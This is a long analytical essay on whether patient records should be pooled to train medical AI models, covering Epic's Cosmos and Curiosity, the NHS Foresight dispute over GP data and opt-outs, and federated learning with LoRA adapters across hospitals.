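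Few hospitals have enough patients with sickle cell disease to train a useful model on their own cases. When Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of sickle cell crises in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, only 1,933 of the 11.8 million patients in their test set met the criteria. About a third of those had a crisis within two years. At the same rate, a hospital with 500,000 patients would have about 80 who met the criteria, 28 of them with a crisis. A hospital that serves a large Black community would have more, because the disease is much more common among Black people.

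The 11.8 million patients came from Cosmos, the largest working example of pooled hospital records and the main evidence for the case.

### How Epic gathers the records

Epic Systems sells software that hospitals use to write and store patient records, and its customers can join Cosmos, a database that combines those records. Each member agrees to contribute its records in de-identified form, which HIPAA permits without patients' consent, and its staff can then apply to use the combined database. By August 2025, 310 health systems in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia had joined, contributing records of more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters (visits, admissions and other contacts). A year later, Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, gave the totals as over 320 million patients and 23 billion encounters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI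 ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

Epic also merges each patient's records from different participating systems into one history. Of the 118 million patients whose records trained the first models, 42% had records from at least two organisations. Hospitals that de-identify their records separately before pooling them would struggle to match records belonging to the same patient. The merged histories still lack records from hospitals outside Cosmos.

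According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, a user must belong to a participating organisation and get approval, and access cannot be bought. A council that the participants elect governs the database. Epic's page does not describe the participants' contract, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a hospital that leaves may withdraw its records, or whether a hospital can refuse a particular use such as training a model. Advocate Health (2026), a health system that announced in February that it was joining, presented Cosmos to its staff mainly as a research resource.

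### How Curiosity simulates a patient's future

Epic and researchers at Microsoft and Yale trained a family of medical event models, first named Comet and now called Curiosity, on part of Cosmos. They used records from January 2012 to April 2025 for adults who had at least two face-to-face encounters within two years. This gave them 118 million patients and 115 billion events, which they turned into 151 billion tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. They held back a random tenth of the patients for testing.

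The sequence for the 71-year-old woman who came to an emergency department short of breath opens with tokens for her sex, race, age band and the period in which her records begin. The next tokens mark the start of the emergency visit, the department and her complaint. Pneumonia has the diagnosis code J18.9 and becomes two tokens, J18 for the category and 9 for the detail. A blood test result also becomes two tokens, one naming the test and one showing which tenth of all results hers falls into, so the exact figure is lost. Amoxicillin, J01CA04 in the international drug classification, becomes J01, CA and 04. Time tokens stand for the gaps between events, from a few minutes to six months. The vocabulary has 7,105 tokens.

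In training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. To make a forecast, researchers give it a patient's history and draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. They add that token to the history and draw another, continuing until the simulated record covers the forecast period. They repeat this from the original history to produce dozens of alternative futures.

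The researchers forecast a patient's risk by counting simulated outcomes. Suppose they run 60 two-year simulations for one patient. A heart attack occurs in 11, 44 reach two years without one, and 5 hit the length limit before either happens. The researchers discard those 5 and estimate the risk as 11/55, or 20%. They can also estimate the patient's risk of a stroke or a hospital admission from the same simulations, with no further training.

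Discarding the unfinished simulations introduces a bias. Patients with many recorded events use up the allowance fastest, so the remaining simulations are not fully representative. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, where they describe a later version of the model.

### What the scaling study varied and found

The claim that models improve predictably with data rests on a scaling study that Waxler and colleagues ran before they trained the final models. They trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at four fixed budgets of computation. On a fixed budget, a larger model can process fewer tokens. A model that is too small cannot capture the patterns in the records, and one that is too large is trained on too few records, so the size with the lowest loss is somewhere in between.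 Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the events that came next.

The team found the best model size at each of four computing budgets, and the results followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the computation by a given factor always multiplies the best size by a fixed factor. The best number of parameters grew with computation raised to the power 0.520, and the best number of training tokens with computation raised to the power 0.512. With 100 times the computation, the best model therefore has about 11 times as many parameters (100^0.520) and should be trained on about 10.6 times as many tokens (100^0.512). Because model and data should grow together, a developer with plenty of computers but few records soon gets less than it could from its money.

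Models with lower loss also made better clinical predictions. Scores rose along S-shaped curves as loss fell, and most of the curves had not levelled off. For predicting readmission within 30 days, the AUROC was 70.6% for the model with 62 million parameters, 72.3% for the one with 119 million and 77.0% for the one with 1 billion.

The study's estimate of how much data a model needs has held up less well. Waxler and colleagues estimated the best ratio to be about 1,000 tokens per parameter, far higher than for ordinary language models. Their largest model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens by going through the same 136 billion about 12 times. When Nagarathnam and colleagues repeated the analysis with richer records and a better-tuned training procedure, they got a ratio of about 75.

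Even the lower figure gives some support to pooling. The newer records average 1,685 tokens per patient, so a health system with a million patients would have about 1.7 billion tokens. At 75 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 22 million parameters, while the new Curiosity model has 4.3 billion. However, a single system can work around this shortage by training on its records repeatedly, as Epic did, or by starting from a model that someone else has trained.

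### Curiosity against models built for one task

Waxler and colleagues tested the models on 78 tasks. For most of these, they also trained task-specific models, using regression, decision trees and sometimes a neural network like Curiosity's. Each was trained on up to five million patient histories labelled with the relevant outcome, whereas Curiosity was not trained for any particular task. Epic reports that Curiosity did better on a majority of the 78 tasks. The published scores for the largest model, by AUROC or average error unless the table gives another measure, break down as follows.

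| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Largest Curiosity model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after a change of diabetes treatment | 14 | 10 |
| Outcomes after a change of blood pressure treatment | 10 | 4, with 2 ties |
| Outcomes after a change of cholesterol treatment | 8 | 0 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | 5 | 4 |
| First diagnosis of a disease | 6 | 1 |
| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | 18 |
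| Number of visits, length of stay, readmission | 5 | 5 |
| Events within a single visit | 12 | 12 by PR-AUC, against a method that repeats the patient's past events |

Curiosity's 18 wins at telling similar diseases apart are less impressive than they look. The test patients all had one of nine liver, gallbladder and pancreatic diseases, or one of nine rheumatic diseases. The task-specific models were trained on a much wider mix of patients, and most of them scored close to 50% on these similar cases. For pancreatic cancer, the task-specific model scored 48.1% and Curiosity scored 81.8%. The team argues that a wide mix is fairer because a working system would have to handle all kinds of patients, but a model trained specifically to separate the nine diseases in each group would have been a stronger baseline.

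Without those 18 tasks and the 12 on single visits, the largest Curiosity model was ahead on 24 of 48. That is a strong result for one model with no task-specific training, and a hospital might prefer it to maintaining 48 separate models. The cholesterol results remain unexplained. The counting method may partly explain the weaker results on first diagnoses, because the smallest risk above zero that 60 simulations can produce is 1/60, or 1.7%, and fewer than 1.5% of patients developed any of the six diseases. Curiosity led on all six by PR-AUC, a measure based on precision and recall that is better suited to rare outcomes.

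These comparisons test whether one general model can replace many task-specific ones when both kinds are trained on the pooled records in Cosmos. A test of pooling itself would need to compare a model trained on pooled records with one trained on a single hospital's patients.

### More patients or more hospitals

The scaling study has a similar gap. It varied the size of the models and the amount of training data, but not the number of health systems that supplied the records. To separate the effect of more records from the effect of more systems, a team could train one model on two million patients from a single large system and another on two million drawn from 300 systems, then test both at a hospital that contributed to neither dataset. Waxler and colleagues split their data by patient, so the test patients came from the same pool of health systems as the training patients, and the scores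 do not provide external validation. The study therefore supports collecting more records, but a very large health system could cite it as a reason to train alone.

Any gains in the later model are hard to attribute to more patients, because Nagarathnam and colleagues made other changes at the same time. They raised the number of patients from 118 million to 191 million, including 49 million children, and the number of tokens to 321 billion. They also quadrupled the size of the model, doubled the length of history it can read, and added vital signs, drug doses, births and deaths. Readmission AUROC in adults rose from 77.2% to 79.9%, and the average error in predicting length of stay fell from 2.85 to 2.77 days. Predictions of new disease barely changed, and those for asthma got slightly worse.

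Laboratory results improved most, with errors 18% to 46% lower. The earlier models sorted each result into one of ten equal groups, so a mildly raised value could fall in the same group as a critical one. The new model uses 30 groups, with more detail at the extremes, and that alone may account for much of the gain. The team says its comparisons cannot separate the effect of better inputs from the effects of a larger model and better training.

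Even pooled records can contain too few cases of a rare event to evaluate a model. With 19 million test patients, asthma attacks and sickle cell crises were still too rare in children under two for the team to score predictions reliably.

Some developers have trained models on data from far fewer people. The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1,000 conditions using health records* describes a model trained on a little over 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a research study of volunteers. Its developers evaluated it, without fine-tuning, on 1.93 million people in Denmark. Delphi-2M and Curiosity have different inputs and test patients, so comparing their scores doesn't establish which approach is better, but a model can evidently cover many diseases without training on data from 100 million patients.

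### What coded events leave open about notes

Curiosity is a medical event model trained without doctors' notes. Waxler and colleagues also excluded images and free-text test results, and they named notes among the additions that would fill gaps that coded events leave. The August 2026 model added many kinds of data but no notes. Epic's public description of Cosmos mentions vital signs, birth records, social circumstances and patient-supplied data, but not notes.

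The case for pooling coded events is easier to make than the case for pooling notes. Names are harder to remove from notes, and across hundreds of millions of patients even a very low rate of misses would expose many people. The benefit of pooling notes is also uncertain. Notes contain much that codes lack, so pooling them might add more than pooling codes has. On the other hand, a developer of a clinical language model can start from a general model that has already learned English and a good deal of medicine from public text. Curiosity started from random weights and learned only from patient records, so the amount of data it needed is a poor guide to how many notes a language model needs.

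### Control by one vendor

Only Epic's customers can join Cosmos, and Epic's share of the acute-care market is 43.7%, according to Fierce Healthcare. Hospitals that use other vendors' software cannot contribute records, and they cannot buy access because the rules prohibit selling it. This prohibition has the clear benefit of also keeping out data brokers.

Epic plans to build Curiosity into its records software in March 2027. One company would then supply the software that collects the records, manage the pooled data, train the model and show doctors its predictions. A hospital that changed vendors would also lose the predictions, and a rival vendor without comparable data would struggle to offer a substitute. Independent checking is also difficult, because Epic employs 11 of the 17 researchers who wrote *Curiosity-0826-4B* and scientists outside the participating organisations cannot rerun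 the tests on Cosmos.

Epic (2026) answers that the contributing health organisations lead the governance framework, and maintains that researchers cannot extract patient data from the model. It also lists Daniella Meeker of Yale, one of the researchers on the 2025 paper, under the Cosmos Governing Council. An elected council is a real check on what Epic does with its customers' data, but it represents only those inside the pool, so a hospital on other software has no vote.

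Epic compares Cosmos patients with the US census by age, race, ethnicity, insurance and social vulnerability, and describes them as representative of people who seek care. Waxler and colleagues also call its US patients largely representative, with some variation. These comparisons address the concern that whole groups of patients are missing, but they do not show that Cosmos captures how hospitals outside Epic's customer base practise medicine, and varied practice was one of the reasons for pooling records.

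### The cost of waiting

Epic's executives make the most direct case against waiting. Faulkner told customers in August 2026 that Curiosity could suggest answers "even when there's no published study to review". Carl Dvorak, who heads Epic's international business, urged them not to "find another reason to wait", because patients are already turning to AI tools and may stop trusting health systems that lag behind.

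Delay harms patients only if the predictions would lead to better care. The best evidence that they could comes from the tests on similar diseases. For most of the 18, Curiosity had estimated a risk of at least 10% for more than a quarter of patients weeks before their diagnosis. Earlier treatment can matter a great deal for diseases such as pancreatic cancer. But a doctor who already suspects cancer orders tests, and those orders appear in the record that the model reads. Waxler and colleagues say they cannot tell from their analysis whether the model identified the risk before doctors did or picked up on their suspicions.

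Patients who receive a drug differ from those who don't, so a forecast of what usually follows a prescription is not an estimate of the drug's effect. Pooling more records makes the forecast more precise but doesn't remove this problem.

Epic's research partners are more cautious than its executives. Nagarathnam and colleagues, who include doctors and researchers at Stanford, Yale and three other institutions, write that several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible. They call for studies that follow patients forward in time and for checks at each hospital that uses the model. Some of this work has begun, with twenty organisations validating Curiosity, and Epic promises a case-by-case evaluation before it enters any workflow. In an early study of 3,000 emergency patients with abdominal pain, Yale researchers found that Curiosity predicted admissions after a return visit better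 than a conventional model, according to Fierce Healthcare. The tests published so far measure how well Curiosity predicts, but not whether patients do better when their doctors see the predictions, so nobody can say how much a year's delay harms patients.

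## The case for strict limits on reuse

Supporters of strict limits on reuse worry about what happens when patients discover that their records were used for a purpose nobody told them about. They can accept that more records make better models, but they argue that the barriers between institutions protect the trust that lets patients speak openly to doctors, and that patients are owed this protection even if a model would benefit them. Epic's executives, by contrast, judge the harm of delay by the patients who might have had better care.

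### Confidence, purpose and trust

A patient has little choice about telling her GP that she drinks heavily or that her husband hits her, because keeping quiet could get her the wrong treatment. Ali, a trainee GP, writes that patients "trust us with their most intimate stories", and that most doctors have taken this to mean they should share nothing without consent.

Supporters of strict limits argue that permission to use a record for a patient's care does not cover another use just because that use is worthwhile. A doctor who told a patient's story at a dinner party would wrong her even if he left out her name and she never found out. The comparison is imperfect because nobody hears her story when a computer trains a model, and many people who would object to the dinner party would not object to the training. Supporters can reply that patients should decide for themselves which uses they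 object to.

A health service cannot ask 57 million people about every project, but it can state a purpose when it collects their records and keep to it. If nobody asked patients for consent, the stated purpose is their main assurance about how their records will be used, so broadening it weakens their protection more than it would for patients who had signed a consent form.

Supporters of strict limits predict that people who feel misled will opt out of research or tell their doctors less, which would harm both research and care. Training a model also makes it harder for patients to withdraw their data later. ZME Science reports that nobody can remove one person's record from a model like Foresight once it is trained. The developer would have to train it again without that record.

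### How Foresight came to use GP records

Foresight, like Epic's Curiosity, is a medical event model. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it inside NHS England's secure data environment. An earlier version had run at two NHS trusts, according to NIHR Maudsley Biomedical Research Centre (2025). NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the national version's training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers' poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

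Some of the events came from GP records that the NHS had begun collecting in 2020 for pandemic planning and research. The researchers accessed these records through COVID-IMPACT-UK, a programme that studies how Covid-19 and other health conditions affect each other. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of Health Data Research UK, runs the programme, and sixteen universities are its data controllers.

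NHS England's Advisory Group for Data comments on requests to use NHS England's records. According to the group's minutes of 12 June 2025, in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), a separate panel representing GPs reviewed the programme in June 2020 and July 2021, and the Advisory Group reviewed it in February 2024. The minutes also state that the pandemic GP records are for Covid-19 purposes only.

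The researchers announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's version of the announcement, named hospital admissions and Covid-19 vaccination rates as examples of the training data, but not GP records. On 15 May, an NHS England official told the Advisory Group for Data that this use of data was "novel" and that staff were working on the governance of such projects, according to the minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025).

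GPs' leaders objected within a month. The joint GP computing committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that anyone was using GP data collected for Covid-19 research to train an AI model, as Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported on 4 June. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing data in the model and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner. David Wrigley of the BMA also wanted NHS England's assurances in writing, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

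NHS England agreed to pause the project while its own data protection officer carried out a review. It defended the project in a statement to the press but did not say whether it would refer itself to the regulator. It said that GPs' representatives had reviewed the data sharing agreement, that only approved researchers had worked on the data, and that results could leave the environment only after NHS staff had checked that no patient could be identified from them.

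The pause also drew attention to the programme's other work. NHS England had already told the researchers that they could start no new projects under the agreement, according to the 5 June minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). A week later, the Advisory Group supported four of the final eight projects awaiting a decision. It did not support the other four, mostly because Covid-19 was not central enough to them. It also asked whether any of the eight would use AI, and advised openness about projects that create models.

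### What medConfidential alleges

The campaign group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner on 6 July 2025. In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the group alleged that Foresight began in 2023 without review by either the Advisory Group or the GPs' panel, that Health Data Research UK approved the project itself, and that the training went beyond the Covid-19 purpose. It also claimed that more than 100 other projects had avoided the Advisory Group in the same way. The document's language is hostile throughout, and the published minutes do not establish its accusations of deception.

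Parts of the complaint go beyond its evidence. It states that the Advisory Group failed to support the majority of the pending projects, but the minutes show an even split. It also presents the ban on new projects as an immediate response to questions about Foresight, but the minutes record only that NHS England had already imposed the ban, with no reason or date.

Other allegations are consistent with the official record. The group's minutes describe Foresight's use of data as novel, which is hard to reconcile with the group having already reviewed it thoroughly. NHS England publicly defended the project by saying that GPs' representatives had reviewed the agreement, which is a weaker claim than saying they had reviewed the model.

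The dispute then became harder for outsiders to follow. The Advisory Group heard an update on Foresight in a confidential session on 7 August 2025, and NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) give no details. A year later, the project team posted a preprint. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it contains no results from the secure environment because the team had not asked NHS staff to check any before the pause. medConfidential adds that nobody has submitted the project for approval since, and that NHS England's investigation report appears not to be public. It is also unclear whether the Information Commissioner has decided on the complaint.

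They also ask what evidence the researchers had for the benefits they advertised in 2025. According to the May announcement, which was mostly cautious, the model "could" transform care and might help find patients at high risk. NHS England went further in its case study, writing that the unfinished model "demonstrates significant potential benefits". If the campaigners are right about the preprint, nobody outside the project can yet judge whether Foresight predicts anything well.

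### Was training a Covid-19 purpose?

The researchers have a reasonable case that training the model was Covid-related research. To estimate how the pandemic changed the course of heart disease, a model must learn how heart disease usually progresses, which requires many records that do not mention Covid-19. NHS England described the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic. The May announcement also said that the model was restricted to Covid-related research, although the team was exploring how to expand its scope.

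Critics can point to the model's intended uses. The announcement's examples were predicting hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses, and the poster lists forecasting demand, sorting patients by risk and imitating clinical trials. A model trained on 40,000 types of event acquires a general ability to predict illness, and restricting what people may later ask it does not narrow what it has already learned from the GP records.

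The Advisory Group's decisions on the final eight projects best show how strictly NHS England's advisers read the limit. The group supported a study of how people with an irregular heartbeat used health services before and after the pandemic. Most members opposed a simulation of how services find and treat disease of the aorta, because Covid-19 had been added to a wider project. Foresight looks more like the aortic study. However, the group never voted on Foresight, and its members disagreed about how to apply the limit, with two willing to let the aortic study go ahead.

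This weakness will probably affect any general model, because developers want it to answer questions nobody has thought of yet, while a purpose limit requires someone to say in advance what the records are for. A narrow model that predicts which Covid-19 patients will need intensive care fits such a limit easily.

### Who was entitled to approve it?

NHS England bases its position on the agreement. It had approved a programme, which the GPs' panel had reviewed, and Foresight was one of the programme's projects. The Data Science Centre handled individual proposals and involved members of the public in approving them. medConfidential quotes the centre's written procedure, under which a board approved or rejected each new proposal, on average within a month. A programme like this saves researchers from applying again for every study, and speed mattered a great deal in 2020.

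The campaigners answer that the centre had no authority to make such decisions. They quote NHS England's register of data uses, which lists sub-licensing as not permitted under the agreement, and its public statement that the GPs' panel also reviews applications involving GP data. RCGP (2025) cited GPs' legal position as data controllers, and its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". GPs had supplied the records, so their representatives could reasonably expect to hear about a new kind of use before the press did.

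Both accounts can be true. The GPs' panel could have reviewed the programme in 2020 and 2021 without learning that a project would later train a generative model on the records. If medConfidential is right that Foresight started in 2023, the panel's last recorded review came about two years before it began. NHS England may still have met the terms of its agreement, which is a question for the regulator. But approval for a set of studies on heart disease and Covid-19 does not clearly cover a general model of the nation's health. NHS England itself described the use as novel, which is the best reason to think it needed a fresh review.

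Whether Foresight counted as a pandemic use may also affect whose records belonged in the training set. According to medConfidential, NHS England did not apply the national data opt-out to pandemic uses. If Foresight was not a pandemic use, that exception would not apply, and NHS England would have to justify including people who had opted out by relying on its view that the opt-out does not cover de-identified data.

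### May the model leave?

The two sides are closest on where the trained model should be kept. NHS England says the model always stays in the secure environment, and medConfidential describes it as being in a locked folder there. Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford, quoted by DESIblitz, says such models should remain "under strict NHS control" because rich health data are so hard to anonymise.

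Nobody has shown that the model would be safe to release. DESIblitz reports that the researchers had not tested whether it had memorised sensitive details from its training data. The British Heart Foundation called that data "anonymous", but medConfidential objects that the records still include the dates of events such as childbirth, which could identify a patient. According to ZME Science, Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, conceded that it is "very hard" to be completely certain that nobody could be identified from such a dataset.

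medConfidential would let only findings leave. Researchers would use the model inside the environment to discover, for example, which patients respond best to a drug, and then publish that result for doctors to check and challenge. The group's example is RECOVERY, the British trial that showed dexamethasone helped some Covid-19 patients. This would work well for research, but it would not put predictions in front of a doctor treating a particular patient. For that, the hospital would need either a copy of the model or a secure way to send the patient's history to it.

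The restriction will matter more if the team gets access to clinicians' notes. Both the announcement and NHS England's case study call the current dataset "broad but shallow" and express a hope of adding notes. These would bring Foresight closer to a clinical language model, but they would also make it harder to show that the model contains no personal information.

### Do patients withdraw when trust falls?

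The clearest evidence comes from 2021, when the government planned a large new collection of GP records called GP Data for Planning and Research. The share of people in England with a national data opt-out rose from below 1% to above 5%, according to a minister's letter quoted in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a population of 57 million, that is an increase of more than two million people. medConfidential says the scheme collapsed within weeks of its launch.

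More recent rises in opt-outs have been much smaller. In his August 2026 letter to MPs, the health innovation minister James Frith reported about 20,000 extra opt-outs when NHS England announced the Federated Data Platform in 2023, and about 60,000 more, or about 0.1% of the population, in the four months before the letter. The platform connects data held by different NHS organisations, and the American company Palantir leads the group of suppliers (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). The government had until December 2026 to decide whether to extend the contract.

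Frith attributed the recent rise in opt-outs to media interest rather than to anything the platform had done, but also wrote of being "concerned about mistrust of Palantir". The media did have something to report. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) says that in July NHS England admitted its paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data. These opt-outs are evidence of concern about secrecy and a controversial supplier. The letter's figures do not link them to Foresight or to training models.

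An opt-out does not keep a patient entirely out of such projects, either. ZME Science reports that people who had refused to share their GP records were excluded from that part of Foresight's data, but the refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. The only way a patient can be certain of staying out is to withhold information from her doctor. That would be the most serious harm, because it would damage her own care as well as the data. The opt-out figures cannot show whether this happens, since they count only people who refuse further uses of their records.

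GPs can withdraw data too, and on a much larger scale. In May 2026 the BMA urged practices in England to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share patient data for purposes other than care (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). It asked them to tell their regional NHS boards and to forward any new requests to the BMA.

Much of the campaign was about the GPs' contract. Almost 17,000 GPs had voted to reject new terms that the government then imposed, and the BMA wanted to show how much the health service depends on data from general practice. Its GP committee chair, Katie Bramall, also mentioned confidentiality and the harm done by organisations whose values may not match the NHS's. The campaign is weak evidence that GPs fear for privacy, but good evidence that a national dataset built on voluntary sharing can shrink when relations with GPs go bad for any reason.

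Surveys add little evidence about training models on patient records. *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that people in the United States are less willing to use AI for healthcare if it needs their personal data, and that about 89% want human oversight of its answers. The survey, conducted for the information company Wolters Kluwer, polled only 254 people and asked about patients using AI tools themselves. Someone might refuse to type symptoms into a chatbot but be content for a university to train a model on de-identified records.

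### What patients lose when research stops

Patients also have an interest in the research that strict limits prevent. Chris Tomlinson, who leads Foresight, argues that national data let a model learn from minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. If a national dataset shrinks because some groups trust the health service less than others, it will also become less representative.

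The Advisory Group's minutes contain a small example of the drawback of strict limits. Members noted the potential importance of the aortic disease study, but most opposed it because it went beyond the Covid-19 purpose. Patients with undiagnosed aortic disease gain nothing from that decision, and many of them would surely have agreed to the study if asked.

Some evidence suggests that the public would support such work if certain conditions were met. NIHR Oxford Health Biomedical Research Centre's *Children and young people broadly support health data research* reports that young people are broadly in favour but want safeguards. Their support is for research in general and cannot be taken as agreement to train a generative model on records collected for another purpose.

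Foresight's critics do not oppose research on GP records. In June 2025, as the dispute became public, people from the BMA, the RCGP and medConfidential attended the oversight group of OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for analysing GP records, according to OpenSAFELY (2025). Pulse reported that NHS England had recently written to practices about opening that platform to research beyond Covid-19. An authority that finds the original purpose too narrow can change it openly before researchers begin, which removes much of the conflict between purpose limits and useful research.

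medConfidential itself accepts that Foresight "could have been done safely" and under the agreed rules. The researchers would have had to ask the GPs' panel before training, and GPs might have refused or demanded changes. Even so, a review in 2023 would probably have taken weeks or months. On the campaigners' account, the project had still not been submitted for approval more than a year after the pause.

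## The case for leaving records in place and moving the model

Foresight ran into trouble because researchers trained it on records that the NHS had gathered from thousands of GP practices for another purpose. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its records, trains a copy of a shared model on them, and shares only the changes to the model, so no central copy of the records exists that could later be used for another purpose. A hospital that objects to the project can stop training. Hospitals can also take part regardless of which company supplies their software, which Epic's Cosmos does not allow.

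Federation does not settle whether anyone may train on the records. GPs who object to a general model learning from pandemic records would probably object just as much if the training ran on their own computers. But they would know about the training and could refuse to run it.

### One round of training

Suppose three hospitals want to train one model for discharge notes while keeping their records in place. Kokash, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare*. A coordinator sends all the hospitals the same starting model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own notes for a set number of steps and returns the changed weights. The coordinator combines the three sets of weights into one new model and sends it out to start the next round.

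The standard way to combine them is federated averaging, in which each site's weights count in proportion to its data:

new weight = (n₁/N) × w₁ + (n₂/N) × w₂ + (n₃/N) × w₃

Here w₁ is the value the first hospital sent back for one weight, n₁ is the number of notes it trained on, and N is the total for all three. If the hospitals have 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 notes and send back 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, the new value is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.19. The coordinator does the same for every weight.

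If each hospital used the simplest training method and took one step per round on all its notes, this rule would reproduce pooled training exactly, because the average would equal one step on the combined notes. That would take a huge number of rounds, so hospitals take many steps between exchanges. Their copies of the model then diverge as each adapts to its own hospital's patients and writing habits, and averaging them may produce a mediocre model even if each copy is good. The rule also gives more weight to large hospitals, so a small children's hospital might have the least influence on the model even if its patients are the most unusual in the group.

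### The cost of moving a whole model

A model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), takes up 16 GB. In each round, every hospital downloads the model once and uploads it once. With ten hospitals and twenty rounds, that makes 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 transfers, or 6,400 GB in total and 640 GB per hospital.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, consider exchanges of this kind infeasible with the computers and networks most hospitals have. The network is probably the smaller problem, since a 1 gigabit per second connection can carry 16 GB in just over two minutes. Memory is a harder limit because a computer that trains all 8 billion weights must also store running calculations for each of them, which take up several times as much space as the model.

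### Training a small adapter instead

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the traffic and the memory. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves the matrix unchanged and learns a correction to add to it.

The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the hospital trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/128 as many. Their product is the same size as the original matrix, but each of its rows is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. The number 16 is the adapter's rank, and it limits the corrections the adapter can make. The limit does little harm if a model needs only a few broad adjustments to read a hospital's notes.

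Li and colleagues trained adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The adapters total 41.9 million parameters, about 0.5% as many as the model has, and take up 84 MB at 16 bits per parameter. The ten hospitals would therefore exchange 34 GB over twenty rounds, instead of 6,400 GB for the full model. Training needed at most 14 GB of graphics memory, which fits on one consumer graphics card, partly because the team compressed the frozen model to 4 bits per weight.

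Li and colleagues say in their introduction that exchanging adapters instead of the whole model cut communication by 98.5%, but they report 99.48% in their results. The higher figure matches their counts. Over two rounds, two sites would have moved 239 GB if they had exchanged the whole model at 32 bits per weight, and they moved 1.25 GB with adapters.

### The trouble with averaging adapters

Averaging adapters creates an error that averaging full models does not. If A and B are single numbers, a hospital's correction is their product. Say that after training, one hospital has B = 1 and A = 1, so its correction is 1, and another has B = 3 and A = 3, so its correction is 9. The average correction is 5, but a server that averages the Bs and the As separately gets 2 and 2, whose product is 4.

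Multiplying out the separate averages shows where the missing 1 went:

(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂) / 4

Half of these terms combine one hospital's B with the other's A, although nobody trained those two matrices together. The difference between the two methods is (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)/4, which here is (−2)(−2)/4 = 1. It is zero if the hospitals have the same A or the same B, and it grows as their adapters become more different.

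Several methods correct or avoid the error that arises when a server averages the hospitals' A and B adapter matrices separately. FlexLoRA averages the products of A and B instead. Combining three rank-16 adapters this way can produce a correction of rank up to 48, so the server keeps only the 16 strongest patterns. FedEx-LoRA averages the matrices separately, then adds back the exact error. With FedSA-LoRA, hospitals share only A and keep their own B. MEDAL avoids averaging by passing one adapter from hospital to hospital for further training, though this may give the last hospital the most influence.

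Hospitals can also keep part of the model private. In *LLM-driven Medical Report Generation via Communication-efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), each hospital trains a shared adapter that captures general reporting patterns and a local adapter that learns the hospital's own reporting style and never leaves the hospital.

The averaging error seems to matter little in practice, at least on a small scale. *Pub2FedIE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the trained adapters of three simulated hospitals in four ways, including separate averaging and averaging of the products. The F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, differed by no more than 0.27 points. The adapters had started from the same values and trained briefly, so they had probably not diverged much. The difference might be larger with ten hospitals training for longer.

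### How Li and colleagues set up their tests

Fed-MedLoRA, the system that Li and colleagues built at Yale, averages A and B separately. The team tested it on two information extraction tasks. In entity recognition, a model marks each problem, test, drug and treatment in a note. In relation extraction, it links details to them. Given "metoprolol 25 mg twice daily", it should mark metoprolol as a drug, then link 25 mg to it as the strength and twice daily as the frequency. The second task covered 16 kinds of detail, including negation, severity and body location.

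The notes came from five sources.

| Source | Kind of notes | Training documents | Test documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Intensive care in Boston | 25 | 25 |
| MTSamples | Publicly available sample reports | 96 | 50 |
| UT Physicians | Notes from a practice in Texas | 65 | 50 |
| i2b2 | Partners Healthcare and Beth Israel Deaconess | 0 | 50 |
| Yale New Haven Health | Records of four patients | 0 | 4 |

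MIMIC-III and MTSamples stood in for hospitals in the two-site test, and the three-site test added UT Physicians. All three were existing annotated datasets rather than hospitals running the software on their own systems, and MTSamples is not a hospital's record store. The i2b2 notes served as an outside test, although some of them come from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III.

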